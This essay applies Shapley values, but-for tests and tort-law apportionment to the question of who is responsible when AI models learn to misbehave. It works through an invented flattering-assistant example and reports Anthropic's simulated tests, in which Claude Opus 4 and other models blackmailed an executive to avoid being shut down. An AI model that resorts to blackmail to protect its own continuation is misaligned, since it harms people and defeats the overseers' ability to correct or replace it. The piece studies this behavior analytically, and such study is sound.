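In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general framework, which they have checked on several training pipelines. It breaks the change in a trait during reinforcement learning into the training pressures behind it. If varied training does favor reward-seeking, as the simplified model implies, the reward creates the pressure and the mix of tasks determines which strategy benefits from it. An engineer might then prevent reward-seeking by changing either the reward or the task mix.

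### A chain with two steps

An invented example shows what the conversions do to causal shares. Suppose the company with the flattering assistant builds a second version by fine-tuning a new model on the first assistant's answers, then training it with the same faulty reward. The table shows how often the second assistant would endorse false claims under each combination.

| Fine-tuning answers | Corrected reward | Faulty reward |
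|---|---|---|
| Honest answers from another source | 0% | 20% |
| The first assistant's flattering answers | 30% | 80% |

The first assistant flattered only because of the faulty reward. If the company had corrected the reward before training either version, the reused answers would have been honest and the second assistant's rate would have been 0%.

One could therefore count the flattering answers as an effect of the reward and attribute all 80 points to it. One could also treat the answers as a separate cause. The reward then adds 20 points if it comes first and 50 if second, so its Shapley value is 35 and that of the answers is 45. Or one could divide the points between the company's two decisions, to use the faulty reward and to reuse the first assistant's answers. Reusing the answers does no harm if the reward is sound, so that decision adds 0 points if it comes first and 60 if second.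 Its Shapley value is 30, and that of using the faulty reward is 50.

| Treatment of the reused answers | Reward | Answers or their reuse |
|---|---|---|
| An effect of the reward | 80 | – |
| The result of a separate decision | 50 | 30 |
| A separate cause | 35 | 45 |

The objective's share ranges from 35 to 80 points, although the company's history is the same in every row. The rows differ in what else can change when the reward is corrected. In the first row, correcting the reward also makes the answers honest. In the last, the answers can stay flattering, so only that row uses the 30% in the grid.

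Assigning responsibility to the earliest choice identifies what would have prevented the whole chain of events, but the rule doesn't specify how far back to look. The faulty reward came from faulty ratings, which may have come from careless instructions to the raters, and finding an earlier cause would cut the reward's share from 80 points to zero. In OpenAI's case, the earliest choice might be the decision to offer a Nerdy personality, which was harmless in itself. The rule also assigns no responsibility to the later decision to reuse the answers, even though different answers would have lowered the rate to 20%.

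Crediting each decision avoids this problem and considers only alternatives the company had. However, the shares depend on how the decisions are listed. Suppose the company made two separate decisions, first to save the answers and then not to filter them, and the data did harm only because of both. The reward now gets 40 points instead of 50, and each of the other two decisions gets 20. The objective's share shrinks as the company keeps fuller records of how it handled its data.

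Treating the loop as one cause makes most sense when it has repeated many times, with each model's answers training the next. The 80 points then don't have to be divided between reward and data. The difficulty returns when another cause is also needed. If the flattery also required a large network, the Shapley value would give the loop and the network 40 points each. Listing the reward and the reuse separately would give them 30 and 20, and the network 30. Counting these two decisions as one loop would thus lower their combined share by 10 points.

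When comparing repairs, it is most useful to state when each change is made and which later steps it can affect. Correcting the reward before training the first version would have removed all 80 points. Correcting it only for the second version would remove 50, because the flattering answers would already be in the data. Replacing those answers while keeping the faulty reward would remove 60. Once the first assistant has written its answers, only the last two repairs are possible for the second version, and the company needs both to bring the rate to zero.

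## Does a causal share settle who is to blame?

Choosing a repair does not require deciding who is to blame. But when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained the causes of a serious misbehavior in May 2026, public discussion turned almost at once to blame.

### Why Claude Opus 4 turned to blackmail

The misbehavior appeared in tests that Anthropic described in 2025. In the best-known one, a model runs a fictional company's email system and learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in up to 96% of runs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often, GPT-4.1 in 80% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These tests were simulations, and Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports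 no such behavior in real use.

Anthropic's short post *Teaching Claude why* considers two explanations. Post-training, which is all training after the first stage of learning from web text, might have accidentally rewarded the behavior. Or the behavior might have come from that first stage, called pretraining, and post-training had failed to discourage it. A longer version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), divides the possible faults of post-training in two. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have encouraged blackmail, or the habit might have spread from training for other abilities.

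They conclude that gaps in the safety training were "largely responsible". Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They think that when Claude was put in charge of an email system, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI behaves in stories about such situations.

To test this, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model, concentrating on the data meant to improve behavior. The rate of misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off early. If those data had rewarded blackmail, the rate should have risen. This is good evidence against the first fault, but it is little evidence about training for other abilities, which the run mostly left out. Kutasov and colleagues also cite later runs in which behavior kept improving during reinforcement learning. But those runs used tasks aimed at harmlessness,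 so a habit learned from coding rewards, for example, would not have shown up there either.

Two other results support a role for pretraining. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had mainly changed how the model behaves as the character called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs before teaching it to chat. The model misbehaved much less, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. With a larger collection that also included documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave), the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

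### Blaming the internet

In a more specific explanation on X, Anthropic said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It added that its post-training had made the problem neither worse nor better.

Many readers took this as an accusation against people who write about dangerous AI. Elon Musk asked, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years about superintelligent AI, and then added, "Maybe me too" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Maybe me too’*). Others blamed Anthropic instead. Vermes, in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, complains that the company would rather blame the internet than its own poor training, although avoiding such failures is its job.

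Another critic, in the essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, accepts for the sake of argument that stories about evil AI make models dangerous. ("Hyperstition" here means that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about.) The essay argues that a company that knew this and trained on the stories anyway would still be the one endangering people, while most of the writers had no idea anyone would train an AI on their work. The essay also warns that the theory pressures critics of AI companies to keep quiet.

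The charge is fair to the post on X but less fair to the research. Kutasov and colleagues write that the Claude 4 results made clear that Anthropic needed to improve its safety training, and they favor a gap in that training as the explanation. They never blame novelists. Internet text being the source of the behavior and the safety training having a gap can both be true, and the company chose to publicize the first.

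### A remedy may not reveal the cause

The evidence that stories about evil AI were the source of the misbehavior is weaker than the post on X suggests. It comes largely from adding stories about well-behaved AI to the training data, which can reduce misbehavior whatever caused it.

The experiment's two blackmail rates alone can't tell us whether the model learned to blackmail from science fiction or from a faulty reward. The new documents cut the rate from 65% to 19%. This reduced the odds of blackmail from 1.86 (65 to 35) to 0.23 (19 to 81), dividing them by about 8. If another model blackmailed equally often because of a faulty reward, and the same documents also divided its odds by 8, its rate would fall from 65% to 19% too.

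The critic of hyperstition offers two other explanations that fit the results. Claude may have learned from stories about people blackmailing each other and cast itself as the disgruntled employee, especially since the affair in the test served no other purpose in the plot. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. In both cases, many stories about kind AIs could have overwhelmed the habit. One reader replied that the experiment at least shows that pretraining-style text can still affect behavior after later training, which makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible. That seems right, but it is stronger evidence for the influence of pretraining in general than for the influence of one kind of story.

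A better test would remove the suspected text and pretrain again. *Alignment Pretraining* did this with much smaller models. On test questions drawn from textbooks, the model trained on ordinary web text chose misaligned answers 40% of the time, compared with 22% for a model whose training text contained almost no discussion of AI. Writing about AI was therefore a but-for cause of some misalignment in that experiment. But adding synthetic text about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training data, reduced misalignment far more than removing the discussion of AI did.

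Anthropic's other experiments support the same conclusion. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar tests lowered its average misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. It would be strange to conclude that Claude had blackmailed executives because its training data contained too few of these conversations.

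### The absence of safety training

That conclusion is correct in one sense, though. If Anthropic had included the advice in Claude's original training, the blackmail would probably have been rare, so the advice's absence passes the but-for test. So does the absence of stories about kind AIs and of safety training with tools. Kutasov and colleagues tested the last of these fairly directly. They added tool descriptions to some safety-training tasks, even though the tasks never required tools, and the model's scores on the blackmail test and similar ones improved somewhat faster.

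But countless other absences also pass the test. No philanthropist paid for a million stories about honest machines, and no rival company sent Anthropic its safety data. If either had happened, Claude might not have blackmailed anyone, but nobody lists these absences among the causes. Philosophers illustrate the same problem with a gardener who goes on holiday without watering the roses. The roses die because he did not water them. They would also have lived if the mayor had watered them, but we don't say that the mayor killed them.

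Watering the roses was the gardener's job, not the mayor's. Similarly, people expect a company that gives a model control of an email system to train it for that situation, but they don't expect a philanthropist to do so. Normal alternatives capture this difference in Halpern and Hitchcock's account of causation, and omissions are especially hard to explain without them. A training run can show how often a model would blackmail with better safety training, but not that people expected this training and didn't expect the philanthropist's stories.

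Someone who names missing safety training as *the* cause is already relying on a view about what the developer should have done, so it would be circular to use that claim as independent evidence that the developer was at fault.

Courts openly use a defendant's duties to choose what to compare his conduct with. In *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, Lando and Schweizer (2021) distinguish two forms of the but-for test. The first compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken due care, and the second with what would have happened if he had not engaged in the activity at all. In their example, due care requires the owner of a cricket ground to build a ten-foot wall, but he builds a nine-foot one, and a ball flies over at more than ten feet and hits someone. The injury would not have happened without the cricket ground, but a wall of the proper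 height would not have prevented it. Most legal scholars agree that courts apply the first form, under which the owner's negligence did not cause the injury.

The choice of baseline also changes Shapley values. In another of their examples, two firms are each allowed to emit 10 units of a pollutant, but firm A emits 15 and firm B emits 25. The loss is the square of total emissions, or 40² = 1,600. If the baseline is emitting nothing, A adds 15² = 225 to the loss when it comes first and 40² − 25² = 975 when it comes second, an average of 600. If the baseline is the permitted 10 units each, A adds 25² − 20² = 225 when it comes first and 40² − 35² = 375 when it comes second, an average of 300.

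| Comparison | Firm A | Firm B | Loss to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm emits anything | 600 (37.5%) | 1,000 (62.5%) | 1,600 |
| Each firm emits the permitted 10 units | 300 (25%) | 900 (75%) | 1,200 |

A's share of the loss falls from 37.5% to 25% because of a rule about how much firms may emit. For an AI company, the corresponding rule would set how much safety training a careful developer provides. Until someone settles that amount, the company's share for omitting some of that training has no definite size.

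### Control, knowledge and alternatives

Even an undisputed cause may deserve no blame. If a driver obeys every rule but hits a child who runs out from behind a van, the driver is a cause of the injury, but few people would blame them. Theories of responsibility usually add conditions about what a person knew and could control.

*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes a strict and a looser version of these conditions. The strict version requires that the person made a free and voluntary choice and actually knew the relevant facts. The looser version, based on negligence, requires only that the person caused the damage and failed to avoid reasonably foreseeable consequences. Learned misbehavior is by definition unintended, so the looser version will usually matter more.

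Chockler and Halpern give the knowledge condition a number. They define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that the agent should expect to have, given what the agent believes. In the pure case, choosing hard optimization has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the ratings are faulty and the network is large. If the ratings are sound, it has a degree of 0, because there is no flattery. Suppose one engineer knows that the network is large but thinks there is only a 5% chance that the ratings reward flattery. The degree of blame for choosing hard optimization is then

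0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05.

A second engineer has read an audit of the ratings and puts the chance that they are faulty at 90%, which gives a degree of blame of 0.9. If both engineers choose hard optimization and the ratings turn out to be faulty, their assistants behave identically. The objective's Shapley value is 26.7 points in both cases, but the second engineer is 18 times as much to blame as the first.

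An engineer could keep this measure of blame low by never looking at the ratings. The negligence standard suggests correcting this by using the beliefs that a careful engineer would have had. If a routine check would have raised the probability to 60%, the first engineer's degree of blame is 0.6.

Blame also depends on what else the person could have done. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) treats an action as blameworthy only in comparison with another action, and only if it makes the bad outcome more likely. In the mixed case, hard optimization raises the rate of flattery by 50 points compared with imitation and by 20 points compared with stopping early. Either comparison is legitimate for a purely causal question, but blame depends on whether the engineer could have chosen imitation. If a manager had ruled it out and early stopping was the only other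 option, the engineer can be to blame for at most the 20-point increase.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) also treats blameworthiness as a matter of degree, from 0 to 1, and defines intention separately. Its definition of intention depends on what the agent wanted as well as what it believed. No retraining experiment could show what the people who trained a model wanted or believed.

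*Beyond Personhood* (2024) points to control as a condition for blaming the model itself. A system that writes "action A is better than action B" may represent a moral judgment, but it is responsible only if it can act on that judgment. A model with an email account can at least send or withhold a threat. But its developer chose the training that shaped how it would use the account, so blaming the model would not excuse the developer.

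### Writers, data gatherers and developers

The causal evidence alone could not settle whether people who wrote stories about evil AI are to blame for the blackmail, but these conditions suggest that they are not, even if the stories were necessary for it. The writers had no say in what Anthropic collected or how it trained Claude, and most could not have foreseen this use of their work. There are so many such stories that withholding any one would probably have changed nothing. Yudkowsky and Musk knew more about AI than most novelists do, but they had no more control over Claude's training, and people who think a technology is dangerous have good reason to say so.

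Silicon Canals originally reported that science fiction was the proven cause. In a correction in October 2026, it said that the research gives no factual basis for holding novelists responsible. The correction is right, but novelists would hardly be to blame even if the research had proved the causal claim.

The people who gathered web text for pretraining had more control. They could have filtered out stories about murderous computers, although the results on filtering suggest that this would have only partly solved the problem. The people who designed the safety training had the most direct control, because they could have included tools in it. Training on conversations had been enough for earlier models, which people used mainly for chat. Leaving out tools was negligent if a careful developer would have expected that training to fail once a model could send email, and an understandable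 mistake otherwise. The blackmail rates, including the 96%, can't settle this, because they all come from tests that Anthropic ran afterward.

Anthropic's knowledge also changed over time. Claude 4 was the first family of models that it tested for misalignment during training, and those tests revealed the problem. Euronews (2026) reports that the company had seen Claude Opus 4 threaten engineers in evaluations before releasing the model. The decision to release it therefore has to meet a stricter standard than the earlier choice of training data, even though the data, the objective and the network stayed the same. In Anthropic's favor, it disclosed the behavior and later changed its training.

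In this case, as is common, one company chose both the data and the objective, so its total responsibility does not depend on how much of the misbehavior each caused. If the data contributed 30 points and the objective 50, Anthropic answers for 80, as it would if the figures were reversed. The company may use the division to decide which team should change its methods, but not to shift any of the blame outside the company.

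The division matters when the choices belong to different parties. Suppose an outside contractor supplied the faulty ratings in the pure case, and the company chose the objective and the network. The contractor's equal share is a third if we count choices and a half if we count parties, as with the two firms and their three toxins. Neither figure reflects whether the contractor hid complaints about the ratings or the company ignored them.

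### How tort law divides damages

Courts face this problem whenever several people injure someone and the law requires them to share the cost. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US law on compensation for wrongful harm, recommends two steps. First, the judge or jury divides the damages by causation as far as possible, working out what each person or group would have caused without the others. Some parts will remain that can't be divided further because they needed several people's acts. For each of these, the judge or jury assigns percentages of responsibility that add up to 100.

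Ferey and Dehez (2016) show in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* that this procedure matches the weighted Shapley value, which divides each joint part of an outcome in proportion to chosen weights instead of equally. In court, those weights can represent fault.

Their main example is an English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). A bank employee whose knee was weak from childhood polio tripped on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. Doctors at a hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the first injury at £53,945 and the consequences of the amputation at £112,008. The doctors had no part in the fall, so the bank had to pay in full for the first injury. The amputation would not have happened without both the fall and the bad advice, and the court held the bank 25% responsible for it and the trust 75%.

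| | Bank | Hospital trust |
|---|---|---|
| First injury | £53,945 | £0 |
| Amputation | £28,002 | £84,006 |
| Total | £81,947 | £84,006 |

Without weights, the Shapley value would have split the cost of the amputation equally, and the bank would have paid £109,949. Causation determined much of the outcome, because the first £53,945 was assigned to the bank on causal grounds before anyone compared faults.

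In the pure case, causation does none of this work. The only part of the outcome to divide is the 80 points that need all three factors. If the people who chose the data, the objective and the architecture have weights w_D, w_O and w_A, the share for the data is

80 × w_D / (w_D + w_O + w_A),

and the other two shares follow the same formula. Each party's fraction of the harm is simply its fraction of the total weight. The next table compares this with the mixed case, where some parts of the 80 points needed only one or two of the factors.

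| Weights for D, O and A | Pure case | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 26.7, 26.7, 26.7 | 35, 20, 25 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 48, 24, 8 | 51.8, 19.8, 8.4 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 8, 64, 8 | 24.1, 41.8, 14.1 |

In the mixed case, each factor's share stays between its effect alone and its but-for drop, whatever the weights. Ferey and Dehez call a division "unobjectionable" if it respects limits of this kind for every person and every group. When every act was necessary, each person's share can range from zero to the full damage, so any division is unobjectionable. A court could assign all the damages to one party without breaking a causal rule. The division then depends on fault, and the Shapley formula adds nothing to that judgment.

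This also weakens the claim that courts implicitly follow the weighted Shapley value. Ferey and Dehez prove that in cases like these, every unobjectionable division corresponds to some set of weights, so any decision a court makes within the limits can be reproduced by choosing the right weights. Such a match is useful for showing that the two-step procedure is consistent, but it doesn't show that the court had good reasons for its percentages.

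Any division of responsibility among redundant causes is open to objection. Suppose two suppliers each provide a batch of faulty ratings that would have caused the whole harm alone. Each supplier should pay for at least the whole harm, because its batch was enough to cause it, but also for none of it, because the harm would have happened without that batch. In such cases, Ferey and Dehez fall back on the ordinary Shapley value, which charges each supplier half.

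French law also recognizes that causation may not settle the shares. In an introduction to the 2022 reissue of Ferey and Dehez's paper, Bruno Deffains explains that wrongdoers in France contribute according to the gravity of their acts and the causal role of those acts. If nobody was at fault, causal role alone decides, and if that gives no answer, the parties pay equal parts. This last rule seems to suit jointly necessary causes without any fault, because it doesn't present equal shares as a finding about causation.

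Victims often do not need to establish how much each party contributed to the harm. Under joint and several liability, a victim may claim the full amount from any one wrongdoer, who must then recover the others' shares from them. If a user lost money because an assistant confirmed a false belief, the companies would have to argue over whether the ratings or the reward contributed more, but the user would not.

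Assigning shares, even arbitrary ones, also has a practical benefit, because it affects how careful people are. Suppose each of the two suppliers could check its ratings for $10,000, and the flattery would do $80,000 of damage if one or both batches were faulty. Under the but-for test, a supplier who expects the other to be careless has no reason to check, because its own faulty batch would make no difference and it would owe nothing. If both reason this way, both are careless and neither pays. With Shapley shares, each careless supplier would owe $40,000, so checking for $10,000 is cheaper. Lando and Schweizer show more generally that the but-for test can encourage carelessness when harms overlap like this, and that both the Shapley value and the NESS test avoid the problem when the parties act at the same time. This is a good argument for using shares, but it would work just as well if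 no true shares existed, because it concerns only the consequences of using them.

### Partial liability

The two-step procedure divides joint damage only among people who did something wrong. Kaiserman defends a rival view, partial liability, under which wrongdoers should pay only to the extent that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. The two views differ most when one wrongful act combines with innocent ones.

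Suppose the contractor in the pure case was careless about the ratings, while the company took all reasonable care in choosing its objective and network. Under the two-step procedure, the contractor has all the fault and pays for all the damage. Under partial liability, the contractor would pay for only part of it, a third if the three factors contributed equally, and the user who suffered the loss would bear the rest.

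Partial liability has some appeal because the contractor did not choose the objective or the network, and the same carelessness would have done no harm with different ones. It may seem unfair for that bad luck to triple what the contractor pays. But the user did nothing wrong, and the contractor could have prevented the whole loss by doing its job. Charging the contractor for all of it also respects the principle that nobody should pay for more than they caused, because the but-for drop for the ratings is the full 80 points.

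The larger difficulty is that partial liability requires causal shares, which joint necessity does not provide. If each necessary condition received an equal share, the contractor could reduce its bill by listing more innocent factors. If it named ten conditions, including the optimizer and the training prompt, it would owe a tenth. Kaiserman elsewhere measures contribution by how close each factor came to being sufficient. This avoids the problem but makes each factor's share depend on how common that factor is in the industry. If other contractors became careless too, the same act would count as a smaller contribution, and this contractor would owe its victim less.

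Partial liability is more convincing when the causes can be measured in the same unit, as when two firms pour different amounts of the same chemical into a river.
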